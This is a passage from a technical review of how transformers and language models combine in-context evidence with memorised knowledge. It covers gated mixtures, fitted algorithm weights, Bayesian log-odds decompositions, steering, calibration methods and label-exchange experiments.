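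For comparison, they trained two more transformers of the same design, one only on prompts with a relevant demonstration and one only on prompts without. They used these as proxies for how well in-context and in-weights learning could perform on the task. The proxies are separate networks, so their errors do not determine the values of $g$ and $h$ inside the main transformer.

To test which source the main transformer used, the researchers ran a version of the flipped-label test that shifted labels cyclically within the common classes and within the rare ones. They trained on between 64 and about a million samples. With more samples, the in-weights reference caught up with the in-context one, and the transformer stopped copying labels from the prompt. This happened sooner for common classes, so at intermediate sizes the transformer memorised the common classes and used the prompt for the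 rare ones.

ICL lasted longer when memorisation was harder. With 95 rare classes, it lasted longer but still faded. With twice the input noise, the in-weights reference never caught up, and ICL did not fade at all. Randomly changing 10% of the labels also favoured ICL, but little ICL remained when 1% or fewer were changed. These results are consistent with selection by test error, but the researchers report only whether answers were right or wrong, so the results are equally consistent with a sum in which one logit dominates.

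They also trained the gated model, with small networks for $g$ and $\alpha$, so they could read the gate directly. It moved towards memory when memory became the better predictor. This shows that ordinary training can learn a sensible gate if the architecture includes one. A recurrent network followed similar trends. Recurrent networks had failed at ICL in the original image-label task, but that task required finding the right demonstration among eight, which is much harder than copying from a single one.

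The in-context reference is the weaker of the two proxies, because a network can still memorise when the prompt contains a relevant demonstration. When prompts had four demonstrations and only one was relevant, this reference ended up memorising the classes and ignoring the prompt, so its error measured in-weights learning instead of in-context learning.

### Omniglot

The Omniglot version had 20 common characters, about 1,600 rare ones and two demonstrations per prompt. The transformer learned in context for the rare characters, then lost the ability as the training set grew, even without noise in the images. It never learned in context for the common characters. Frequency may explain the difference, since each rare character appeared about 200 times in 100,000 training steps, while each common one appeared about that often in the first 200 steps.

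One result contradicts the theory. With very noisy images, the in-weights reference never achieved a lower error than the in-context reference, yet the transformer still lost ICL as the training set grew. If the references are good proxies, the network moved to the worse predictor. They may be poor proxies here, because on common characters the in-context reference did equally well with and without a relevant demonstration, which suggests that it had memorised those characters.

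### Memorised cities in Gemini Nano

Chan, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where someone lives. Four used real names and cities, such as Kaitlyn in Kingston, and four used invented ones. The model learned all four real pairs and two of the invented ones. They then put a false statement, such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg", before each question. The original model always answered Kjheergg. The fine-tuned model gave the memorised city for two people, Kjheergg for four, and a new string for the other two.

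They published log-probabilities, which allow a closer look at the six people whose cities the model had learned. The table converts them to probabilities.

| Person | Memorised city, no statement | Memorised city, after the statement | Kjheergg, after the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trrrrqe | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.0000000004 |
| Kaitlyn | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Cxx1h | 0.77 | 0.0004 | 0.16 |
| Wiesa | 1.00 | 0.0000002 | 0.22 |
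| Liz | 1.00 | 0.00000001 | 0.93 |
| Benjamin | 1.00 | 0.000000000006 | 0.96 |

In a mixture, the memorised city's probability is at least the gate $\alpha$ times the probability that memory alone gives it. For Liz, $\alpha$ can therefore be at most about 0.00000001, while for Trrrrqe it must be almost 1, although the prompts differ only in the name. The gated model permits this, but the gate then provides nearly all of the explanation, and the theory would have to account for why eight equally frequent training examples produced such different values.

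The result for Wiesa is harder to explain. The fine-tuned model's most probable answer was "Kjee", at 0.40. Without the statement, the same model gave Warsaw more than 0.9999, which left less than 0.0001 for all other answers. The original model gave Kjee about 0.0000002 after the statement. Any weighted average of these two distributions would therefore give Kjee less than 0.0001. Adding logits could give it a much higher probability, because an answer that is very improbable in both distributions can beat answers that one of them almost rules out. But fine-tuning may instead have damaged the model's ability to copy an unfamiliar string. The model also generates a name in several tokens, and mixing at each token could produce a string that neither source would produce alone.

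Other false statements led to answers that were neither memorised in fine-tuning nor present in the prompt. When the statement named Hajdúszoboszló, a small Hungarian town, the fine-tuned model sometimes answered Budapest. Nothing would lead a memory predictor that reads only the query to choose Budapest, and a context predictor that only copies labels cannot produce it. The experiment has only eight people, so the frequencies mean little, but even single cases like this show that the two predictors do not explain all of the model's answers.

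### Why in-context learning fades

In the gated model, ICL fades because memory becomes more accurate. A rare class at first has too few samples to memorise, so the gate selects the context. Samples accumulate as training continues, and the gate switches to memory once memory's expected error is lower. Unlike Nguyen and Reddy's account, this explanation doesn't require regularisation, but it does require memory to eventually become more accurate than the context.

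The kind of label noise can determine whether memory is more accurate than copying from the prompt. Suppose there are two labels, each input has its usual label with probability $1-p$, and the prompt contains one relevant demonstration. If the demonstration and the answer have independent noise, copying the demonstration's label is wrong with probability $2p(1-p)$, while always giving the usual label is wrong with probability $p$. At $p = 0.1$, these error rates are 18% and 10%, so training should favor memory. If the same noise affects both, copying is always right and memory is still wrong 10% of the time, so ICL should persist.

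The theory makes no prediction when both predictors can be perfect, as in the experiments on the fading of ICL that Singh and colleagues published in 2023. Chan, Chen and colleagues studied this case by training transformers on noiseless data with a relevant demonstration in every prompt. ICL lasted through millions of training steps in the synthetic task. On Omniglot, it weakened after a few million steps but never disappeared. They suggest that one predictor may still be slightly better in practice, for example if attention is too diffuse to copy accurately. They could not check this, because a network trained only on relevant demonstrations may memorise instead of learning in context.

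Treating memory as an unlimited table also ignores its limited capacity. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ different random processes. For an intermediate range of $K$, the network first generalised to new processes and later memorised the ones it was trained on. The generalising period lasted longer as $K$ approached an upper threshold $K_2^*$, roughly in proportion to $1/(K_2^* - K)^2$, so halving the distance to the threshold made it about four times as long. Above the threshold, the network apparently could not store the processes reliably, and the researchers expect it to keep generalising however many samples it sees.

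### Fitting a mixture of algorithms

A method for fitting mixture weights to a trained network uses the same kind of task. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 ten-state Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The prompt did not identify the chain.

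The paper describes four algorithms that could predict the next state. Two are inference algorithms, which use only statistics of the prompt. One predicts from how often each state has occurred, and the other from how often each state has followed the current one. The other two are retrieval algorithms, which compare the same statistics with the training chains, then average those chains' stored transition probabilities, giving more weight to chains that fit the prompt better.

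For every saved version of the network, they chose the weights $w_a$ that minimised

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\| p_{\text{model}} - \sum_a w_a\, p_a \Big\|^2, \qquad w_a \ge 0,\quad \sum_a w_a = 1$$

where $p_a$ is the prediction of algorithm $a$. The remaining squared error was around 0.001, and about 0.005 when the network was changing from one algorithm to another. If these errors are totals over the ten states, a typical probability was off by about 0.01 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

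The weights also worked on data not used to fit them, which is stronger evidence. Park and colleagues fitted the weights using only sequences from the training chains, then used them to predict how the network's error on new chains would change during training. With 64 training chains, the error on new chains fell when inference from pairs of states took over, and rose again as retrieval slowly replaced this inference. They also repeated the fit with four arbitrary predictors, such as one that always chose the same state, and those weights stayed roughly constant through training. When they fitted the arbitrary predictors together with the original four, the arbitrary ones received almost no weight.

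Retrieval needs the prompt to find the right chain, so even a retrieval weight of 1 leaves the prediction dependent on both memory and context. These weights therefore do not measure how much each contributed. They are also averages over many prompts, whereas the gate of Chan, Chen and colleagues can change with each prompt. This averaging may explain why the network did slightly but consistently better on new chains than the fitted weights predicted. Park and colleagues suggest that the network may use retrieval more readily for sequences from familiar chains.

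A small error also leaves the weights uncertain when the algorithms make similar predictions. If one predicts 0.50 and another 0.52, an output of 0.51, with an error of 0.01 either way, is compatible with any weights. Gibson and colleagues similarly found that, with many training chains, the network's early output was close to both predictors that use single-state frequencies.

### Weights from posterior odds

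Park and colleagues' method needs new weights for every amount of training and every number of chains. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, replaced them with a formula. They considered two predictors, a memorising one, $M$, which assumes that the prompt comes from one of the training tasks, and a generalising one, $G$, which assumes that it comes from the wider distribution that produced those tasks. The output is

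$$\sigma(\eta)\,M + \big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,G, \qquad \eta = \gamma N^{1-a}\,\Delta L - \log 2\,\big(K_M^{\,b} - K_G^{\,b}\big)$$

The quantity $\eta$ is the logarithm of the posterior odds, which measure how strongly a learner should favour $M$ over $G$ after $N$ training steps. The first term is the evidence from training, where $\Delta L$ is how much lower $M$'s average loss is. The second is a prior preference for simplicity, where $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the two predictors. The researchers estimated this complexity by compressing each predictor's code and any stored data. If $\eta = 2$, the memorising predictor gets a weight of 0.88.

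At first the simplicity term dominates and favours $G$, which does not have to store every task. If $M$ has the lower loss, the evidence eventually outweighs the simplicity term, and the network switches from generalising to memorising when $\eta = 0$. If $a$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the time before the switch. That time grows without limit as $M$'s loss advantage shrinks towards zero.

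Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's only free parameters, $a$, $b$ and $\gamma$, to the network's outputs on 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and held back the rest. They did this for 72 sets of conditions, each with 11 training runs. Fitting separate weights instead would often have required over 900 numbers per set. On linear regression, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the network's predictions. Its average agreement with the network was 0.92 on classification, and the rank correlation was 0.97 on a task of guessing the next ball drawn from an urn. The formula also did well on the held-back combinations, which is much better evidence for it than a close fit to the other 80%.

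Wurgaft and colleagues apply the formula only once some mixture of $M$ and $G$ describes the network reasonably well. Some networks trained at a constant learning rate levelled off before reaching full memorisation, although the formula predicts that they would eventually reach it. In three of the classification conditions, the complexity estimate gave the wrong preference between the two predictors, and the researchers corrected it by multiplying the size of the generalising predictor's code by five.

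In the classification task, $M$ ignores the demonstrations and $G$ copies from them, so the two correspond closely to $g$ and $h$. The task is a noisy version of Nguyen and Reddy's. A sum of logits and a mixture of probabilities have therefore both described nearly the same problem well, and neither result shows which rule the network uses.

The weight $\sigma(\eta)$ also stays the same for every prompt. A full Bayesian calculation would update it according to how probable the prompt is under each predictor. If training favours $M$ by 4 to 1 but a prompt is 5 nats less probable under $M$ than under $G$, the weight on $M$ should fall from 0.80 to 0.03.

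### Similar outputs, different circuits

Wurgaft and colleagues make no claim about how a transformer implements the mixture. Even a perfect fit would not show that separate circuits compute the two parts, and the same is true of a sum of logits.

Evidence from inside the networks shows that the two predictors are partly separate but share some components. Park and colleagues could reconstruct the training chains' transition probabilities from MLP neurons when retrieval dominated, but not when inference from pairs did. Narrowing the MLP also suppressed retrieval. Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average. The memorising and generalising strategies that use pairs of states both relied on a first-layer head that attends to the previous state. In the second layer, the generalising strategy used an induction head, while the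 memorising one pooled information from the whole sequence to identify the chain.

Even with this difference, we cannot infer the circuit from the output. In a simplified model, Gibson and colleagues found that the pooling circuit could also generalise optimally to new chains, given a suitable architecture. Two networks could then make the same predictions and receive the same weight on $G$ even though only one has an induction head.

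A fitted weight of zero also does not show that a circuit is missing. When retrieval replaces inference during training, the inference circuit may remain without affecting the output. Park and colleagues propose removing retrieval from such a network to see whether inference returns, but say they do not yet know how to do so.

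## Estimating prior and evidence from outputs alone

Wurgaft and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to training, treating the training data as evidence for one predictor over another. The same rule applies to a single prompt, where the demonstrations are the evidence. In log form, the rule is a sum of a prior term and an evidence term, and researchers can estimate both from a model's outputs without examining its components.

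### Log odds

Suppose a prompt asks for the sentiment of short texts, and there are two hypotheses about its labels. Under $c$, "positive" and "negative" have exchanged meanings, and under $c'$ they have their usual ones. If $x$ stands for the demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives $p(c \mid x) = p(x \mid c)\,p(c)/p(x)$, and likewise for $c'$. Dividing one by the other cancels $p(x)$, and taking logarithms gives

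$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The left side is the log posterior odds. The first term on the right, the log prior odds, does not depend on the demonstrations. The second, the log likelihood ratio, measures how much better $c$ predicts the demonstrations than $c'$ does. If the demonstrations are independent given the hypothesis, their probabilities multiply, so each demonstration adds a separate term to the log likelihood ratio.

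For example, if the prior odds are 400 to 1 against exchanged labels, the prior term is −6 nats. Each demonstration that is 4.5 times as probable under exchanged labels adds 1.5 nats. After four such demonstrations the two hypotheses are equally probable, and after six the log odds favor exchanged labels by 3 nats, a probability of 95%.

If each hypothesis also determines the answer to the query, the probability of an answer equals the probability of its hypothesis, and the margin between the two answers equals the log posterior odds. A sum of logits is therefore the natural form for a model that behaves like a Bayesian reasoner choosing between two hypotheses. The memory part is the log prior odds, and the context part is the log likelihood ratio.

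If the hypotheses only make answers more or less probable, the logits no longer add. Suppose $c$ gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and $c'$ gives it 0.1. A Bayesian reasoner averages these two numbers, weighting each by the probability of its hypothesis. The weight on $c$ is the logistic function of the log posterior odds, which the reasoner can still compute by adding log odds. But the margin can never exceed 2.2 nats, however many demonstrations support $c$.

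The likelihood ratio depends on both the prompt and memory. Estimating how probable a demonstration is under the usual meanings requires knowledge of what the sentence and the label mean, which comes from the model's weights. The prior and the evidence therefore also don't correspond exactly to memory and context.

Predicting coin flips requires little world knowledge, and the correct Bayesian update is easy to calculate. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on sequences of flips from biased coins. The models often started with a biased prior but broadly updated it as Bayes' rule requires, and their errors came mainly from the prior.

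### A fitted sum of prior, evidence and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted this kind of sum to Llama-3.1-8B and other language models. In one of their tasks, the model labels sentences from financial news as Positive, Neutral or Negative. The demonstrations permute the labels, so the model has to follow the new mapping instead of the labels' usual meanings.

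The researchers also changed the model's behaviour by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. They computed the vector by subtracting the model's average internal activity on one set of prompts from its average on a contrasting set. In the sentiment task, the vector pointed from the usual labels to the permuted ones. They then described the log odds of the permuted mapping as

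$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

Here $b$ is the prior term, $N$ is the number of demonstrations, and $m$ is the steering strength. The constant $a$ sets how many nats one unit of steering adds, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ determine how the evidence grows.

The evidence term starts from the assumption that each hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log probability for every label it fails to predict. All the demonstrations follow the permuted mapping, so the usual mapping's loss, and therefore the evidence, should grow linearly with $N$. However, earlier studies had found that a model's error on the $n$th demonstration falls roughly as $A/n^{\alpha}$. These errors sum to about $\frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha}$, so Bigelow and colleagues made the evidence grow at this slower rate, with $\gamma = A/(1-\alpha)$. They took the derivation from Wurgaft and colleagues'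 formula for training.

With $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first demonstration adds 1.5 nats and the sixteenth only 0.19. The model switches to the new mapping when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With a prior term of −6, the switch comes after 16 demonstrations, but steering can move it a long way.

| Steering term $a\,m$ (nats) | Demonstrations needed |
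|---|---|
| −1.5 | 25 |
| 0 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 |

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to the model's behaviour at some steering strengths and predicted its behaviour at others. On the sentiment task, the correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities was 0.96. It averaged 0.98 over five datasets in which the demonstrations answer questions as someone with a particular personality or outlook would. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to express. On the five main datasets, the predicted switching points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97.

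### What the fit tests

Predicting results at held-out steering strengths tests whether steering and demonstrations have additive effects on the log odds. If steering had changed how much each demonstration counted, a formula with separate terms for the two would have missed the resulting change in the shape of the learning curves. Steering mostly shifted the log odds by the same amount however many demonstrations the prompt contained, but only at moderate strengths. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards chance, even after long prompts that would otherwise have produced the new behaviour reliably.

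However, a steering vector is different from a stored association. The researchers varied $m$ and $N$ but fitted a single value of $b$ for each task. The fit therefore tests whether the effects of steering and demonstrations add, but not whether the effects of stored associations and demonstrations do. If a stronger association reduced the effect of the demonstrations, the fit could produce a smaller $\gamma$ for that task. Testing this would require changing the strength of the association, for example by further training, and checking whether $\gamma$ stayed the same.

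Calling $b$ the prior is also an interpretation, because $b$ includes everything that stays constant as the number of demonstrations changes, such as the effect of the prompt's format. Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the prior because it shifts the log odds regardless of the input, but the outputs would be the same if we attributed that shift to the evidence.

A high correlation is fairly easy to achieve here because many of the probabilities are near 0 or 1, and any formula that rises at about the right place will correlate strongly with them. The fit also uses averages over many prompts, which the formula describes better than individual results. It therefore doesn't divide a particular prompt's logit into prior and evidence.

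A Bayesian reasoner with independent demonstrations would have $\alpha = 0$. The slower growth is a correction based on how language models behave and does not follow from Bayes' rule. The results therefore support adding log odds more strongly than the claim that the model performs Bayesian inference.

### Subtracting the output without the examples

The simplest estimate for a single prompt needs only two runs of the model, one with the demonstrations or document and one without:

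$$\text{context part} = \text{margin with context} - \text{margin without context}$$

For a Bayesian reasoner whose hypotheses determine the answers, subtracting the margin without context from the full margin cancels the prior and leaves exactly the log likelihood ratio. The same difference can be computed for any other model, but adding it back to the margin without context always gives the full margin, so this calculation can't test whether the effects of memory and context are additive.

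It also assigns the whole interaction to the context. In the earlier four-cell example, it gives 1.5 of the 2.5 nats to context and 1 to memory.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, used the difference to make models rely more on documents in the prompt. Their method, context-aware decoding, chooses each token from

$$\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{with}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{without}}\big]$$

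where $z_{\text{with}}$ and $z_{\text{without}}$ are the logits with and without the document. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the ordinary output, and larger values exaggerate whatever the document changed. In one of their examples, the document lists three World Cup wins for Argentina, including the one in 2022, but the language model LLaMA still answers "Two". Suppose "Two" leads "Three" by 3 nats without the document and by 0.5 with it. The document has added 2.5 nats to the margin of "Three", and with $\alpha = 1$ the method adds another 2.5, so "Three" leads by 2.

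When documents had a random name in place of the true answer, the method raised LLaMA-30B's rate of giving the document's answer from 9.6% to 37.7%. On a test that asks for altered proverbs, such as a quote that begins "Better late than" and ends in "early", its accuracy rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. The difference therefore contains information about what the context favours.

However, the method assumes that the context is right. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, showed that context-aware decoding and several of its successors share one form. For any two candidates,

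$$\text{new margin} = (1-\tau)\,(\text{margin without context}) + \tau\,(\text{margin with context})$$

The context has no effect at $\tau = 0$, its ordinary effect at $\tau = 1$, and an exaggerated effect above 1. Context-aware decoding uses $\tau = 1 + \alpha$. Suppose a false statement in the context turns a 3-nat lead for Warsaw into a 1-nat lead for London. Setting $\tau = 2$ increases London's lead to 5 nats, while any $\tau$ below 0.75 leaves Warsaw ahead.

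Jiang and colleagues therefore choose $\tau$ separately for each token. They set it above 1 if the context makes the model's top answer more probable, and below 1 otherwise. The more the two distributions differ, the more the method strengthens or weakens the context's influence. When the document was wrong but the model already knew the right answer, this raised accuracy from below 6% to between 16% and 33% across four model families. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) also compares the two outputs at each token. When they are similar, it uses the output without context if one answer has a clear lead, and the output with context if none does.

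These methods set how much each source contributes to a new output. Their success doesn't show how the original model combined the two sources, because the coefficients come from the decoding rule.

### Removing the query instead of the examples

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) subtracted a different baseline in *Calibrate Before Use*. They had found that GPT-3 often favours one label regardless of the query, because that label is frequent in the prompt, appears near its end or was common in training. In one sentiment task, reversing the order of two demonstrations lowered the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 88.5% to 51.3%.

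To measure this bias, they kept the demonstrations and replaced the query with a string such as "N/A". Their method, contextual calibration, then divides each label's probability by its probability for this empty query:

$$\hat q = \text{softmax}(W \hat p), \qquad W = \text{diag}(\hat p_{\text{N/A}})^{-1}$$

where $\hat p$ contains the label probabilities for the real query. They averaged $\hat p_{\text{N/A}}$ over three empty queries, and *RBCorr* (2026) restates the correction as division by this average. For two labels, the method picks the same winner as subtracting the margin for the empty query from the margin for the real one. In one of their prompts, "N/A" had a 61.8% probability of being Positive, a bias of 0.48 nats. A review with a 55% probability of being Positive has a margin of 0.20 nats, so the corrected margin is −0.28 and the answer becomes Negative.

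Contextual calibration resembles context-aware decoding, but it subtracts the model's output for the demonstrations alone, whereas context-aware decoding subtracts the output for the query alone. The output for the demonstrations includes part of the context's effect. Subtracting it leaves the effect of the query, including everything the model's weights store about that query. Contextual calibration was designed to improve accuracy, which it did by up to 30 percentage points.

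Combining the two baselines gives a more useful measure. Suppose a model produces these margins for Positive over Negative:

| Prompt | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations and review | 1.2 |
| Review alone | 0.9 |
| Demonstrations and "N/A" | 0.8 |
| "N/A" alone | 0.5 |

The demonstrations add 0.3 nats to the margin for both the review and "N/A", so they favour Positive whatever the query is. Measured on the review alone, this shift would look like in-context learning. The interaction is $1.2 - 0.9 - 0.8 + 0.5 = 0$, and there is no sign that the model compared the review with any of the demonstrations. With arbitrary labels such as foo and bar, the margins for a model that does compare the query with the demonstrations might be 2, 0, 0 and 0. Neither the query nor the demonstrations alone favour a label, so the interaction is the full 2 nats.

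### Why the baseline matters

No string is entirely neutral. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the query with different strings in a one-example sentiment task, calibrated accuracy ranged from 69.1% with "the" to 79.4% with "the man.", compared with 66.5% without calibration. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a clearer failure in tasks that ask whether a sentence answers a question. If "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two match exactly, and the model is biased towards "entailment". Subtracting that baseline adds a bias against "entailment".

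Removing the demonstrations can fail too, because the demonstrations themselves may create a bias. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026), five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters often gave the same label to almost every query. One of them, iLLaDA, leaned towards "safe" without demonstrations. With four or more, it always answered "unsafe", even though the two labels were equally or almost equally common in the prompt. A baseline without demonstrations would have corrected the bias in the wrong direction.

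Guo and Yuan compared three baselines on 45 combinations of model and label pair in which this collapse occurred at eight demonstrations.

| Baseline subtracted | Cases repaired |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations with an empty query | 16 |
| Query without demonstrations | 4 |
| Average over all test queries, with demonstrations | 45 returned to balance, 36 of them with restored accuracy |

The last baseline can remove the bias by subtracting one number because the bias was nearly the same for every query. It doesn't show where the bias came from, since the average includes both the model's preference for a label word and the effect of the demonstrations. Subtracting it would also remove a real difference in how common the two answers are. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the related point that the label prior can change with the demonstrations, so a correction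 that ignores them may miss important variation.

Subtracting a baseline can only shift the margin, but a model may also give the evidence the wrong weight. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, replace the original margin $m$ with

$$w\,m + b$$

and learn both $w$ and $b$ from the demonstrations, by hiding some of them and testing the model on those. Contextual calibration and similar methods fix $w$ at 1. In one illustration, a model is right only 30% of the time because its margins mostly point the wrong way. The best shift raises this only to 50%, while a negative $w$ reverses the margins and gives 80%. On a sentiment task with five labels, the learned correction raised the accuracy of the language model Qwen2 from about 25% with earlier calibration methods to 44%. No choice of prior could have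 produced that reversal.

### Exchanging the label words

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) compares two prompts without deleting anything. Both contain the same sentences and the same two label words, but the labels are swapped between the classes. In one prompt, the demonstrations label sentences about animals "animal" and sentences about food "food". In the other, they label sentences about animals "food" and sentences about food "animal". If the query is about a wolf, the answer consistent with the demonstrations is "animal" in the first prompt and "food" in the second.

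Let $M_{\text{nat}}$ be the margin for the demonstrated answer with the natural labels and $M_{\text{ex}}$ the same margin with the exchanged ones. If the demonstrations contribute $R$ nats to the demonstrated answer and the words' usual meanings contribute $P$ nats to the usual answer, then

$$M_{\text{nat}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{ex}} = R - P$$

Solving these equations gives

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{nat}} + M_{\text{ex}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{nat}} - M_{\text{ex}}}{2}$$

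For the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B, the average margins were 5.40 and 0.35. Half their sum is 2.87 and half their difference is 2.52, so the two sources are almost equally strong. This is the same calculation as for reversing every label in Nguyen and Reddy's model, except that the margin now refers to the demonstrated answer instead of a fixed label.

The two prompts have the same length and format and contain the same words, which removes most of the problems with a baseline. A general preference for one word also mostly cancels. If a model always favours "animal" by 1 nat, the preference raises $P$ by 1 for queries about animals and lowers it by 1 for queries about food, so it cancels in the average when both kinds of query are equally common.

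Gao and Gao used four such distinctions, including positive versus negative sentiment and English versus Spanish, with twelve demonstrations in each prompt. They repeated the measurement in Qwen3 models of four sizes and also used the arbitrary labels "foo" and "bar" and the invented words "zorp" and "quil". All margins are in nats.

| Model size | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | $R$ | $P$ | foo/bar | zorp/quil |
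|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.87 | 1.12 |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 1.62 | 1.57 |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 2.43 | 1.88 |

Both $P$ and $R$ grow with model size, but $R$ grows faster. The ratio $P/R$ falls from 1.03 in the smallest model to 0.73 in the largest, so the demonstrations gradually come to outweigh the usual meanings. Two 3-billion-parameter models from other developers, Llama-3.2 and SmolLM3, had values of $R$ and $P$ similar to those of Qwen3-4B.

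### Flipped labels and model size

These numbers help explain an earlier finding about larger models. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) flipped the labels of demonstrations in several classification tasks but scored the answers by the labels' usual meanings. A model that follows the flipped demonstrations should therefore score below 50%. With every label flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Smaller models stayed near or above 50%, as did all the GPT-3 models. The paper describes overriding the usual meanings as an ability that emerges in large models.

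In the Qwen3 models, the change is gradual when we measure it in nats. A model prefers the demonstrated label when $R$ exceeds $P$, and the margin $R - P$ rises from about zero to 1.05 nats. Accuracy can change abruptly as the margin passes zero, even if neither $R$ nor $P$ does.

Accuracy can also be misleading when comparing models. Wei and colleagues found that replacing natural labels with foo and bar reduced accuracy more in small models, and concluded that those models rely more on the labels' meanings. In Qwen3, the same change reduces the 0.6B model's margin by 1.86 nats, to 0.32, and the 8B model's by 4.31 nats, to 2.43. Meaning therefore contributes more nats to the natural-label margin in the 8B model, but a smaller share of it.

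The number of demonstrations matters too. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and found that none ever classified correctly under flipped meanings after a few demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues did get Llama-3.1-8B to adopt permuted sentiment labels, but it needed many more demonstrations than the personality tasks did. If the evidence grows with $N$ while the prior stays constant, a few demonstrations may leave a model below the switching point and a longer prompt may take it past. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different tasks and measures.

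Instruction tuning complicates the comparison. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the PaLM models' accuracy fell as low as 31% with fully flipped labels, but no instruction-tuned version scored below chance. The tuned models were still better at learning arbitrary labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels.

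For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found $R = 7.30$ and $P = 6.75$, about two and a half times the values in the base model. These imply a margin of 14.05 nats with natural labels and 0.55 with exchanged ones. The ratio $P/R$ rose only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.92. If tuning had multiplied every margin by the same number, the model would have given the same answers with more confidence. The Qwen3 result is therefore consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that tuning strengthens both sources, but it doesn't reproduce the loss of flipped-label following in PaLM.

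### Testing whether the two parts add

The natural and exchanged margins alone cannot be used to test the equations that define $R$ and $P$. With two measurements and two unknowns, the equations always have a solution, whether or not the model actually adds $R$ and $P$. A test requires a third measurement, which the arbitrary labels provide.

The labels foo and bar are unrelated to animals or food. If the context part did not depend on what the label words mean, it would be the same with these labels, the meaning part would be zero, and the margin would equal $R$. In Qwen3-4B, the margin is 1.62 for foo and bar and 1.57 for zorp and quil, while $R$ is 2.87. The prediction also fails at the other three sizes, where $R$ exceeds both arbitrary-label margins by at least 0.45 nats.

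This rules out a context part that is the same for all labels, but not every additive split, because the model may copy ordinary words more strongly than arbitrary ones. The demonstrations could contribute 2.87 nats with "animal" and "food" in either arrangement and about 1.6 nats with "foo" and "bar", and context and meaning would still add within each pair of words.

Alternatively, the demonstrations may have more effect when their labels agree with what the words mean. Suppose they contribute 4.15 nats with the natural labels and 1.60 with the exchanged ones, and meaning contributes 1.25 in favour of the usual answer. The margins are then $4.15 + 1.25 = 5.40$ and $1.60 - 1.25 = 0.35$, the same as in Qwen3-4B. The calculation would still give $R = 2.87$ and $P = 2.52$, but these would not be the separate contributions of context and meaning. $R$ would be the average of the two context contributions,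 and about half of $P$ would come from the interaction between context and meaning.

| Explanation | Context part, natural | Context part, exchanged | Context part, arbitrary | Meaning part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words are easier to copy | 2.87 | 2.87 | about 1.6 | 2.52 |
| Agreement strengthens the context | 4.15 | 1.60 | about 1.6 | 1.25 |

The explanations predict different results for ordinary words unrelated to the task. With demonstrations that label animals "river" and food "table", the margin should be near 2.87 if words are easier to copy, and near 1.6 if the margin depends on agreement with the usual meaning. Foo and bar are only a rough version of this test. The 4B model did no better with them than with the invented pair, even though "bar" is an ordinary word, which suggests that familiarity alone doesn't account for the gap.

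A second test would vary the number of demonstrations. If the evidence and the meaning of the words combine additively, $R$ should grow with each demonstration while $P$ stays the same. A change in $P$ would show that the demonstrations also affect how strongly the model uses the meanings, for instance by indicating that the task is to tell animals from food. At twelve demonstrations, $P$ includes any such effect, so it may differ from the model's preference given only the query.

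Gao and Gao favour easier copying as the explanation, because they found more attention heads that help copy the label when it is a word such as "animal" than when it is arbitrary. The four margins they measured for each model are compatible with either explanation, so this evidence had to come from inside the network.

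## Tracing logits to heads and MLPs in pretrained models

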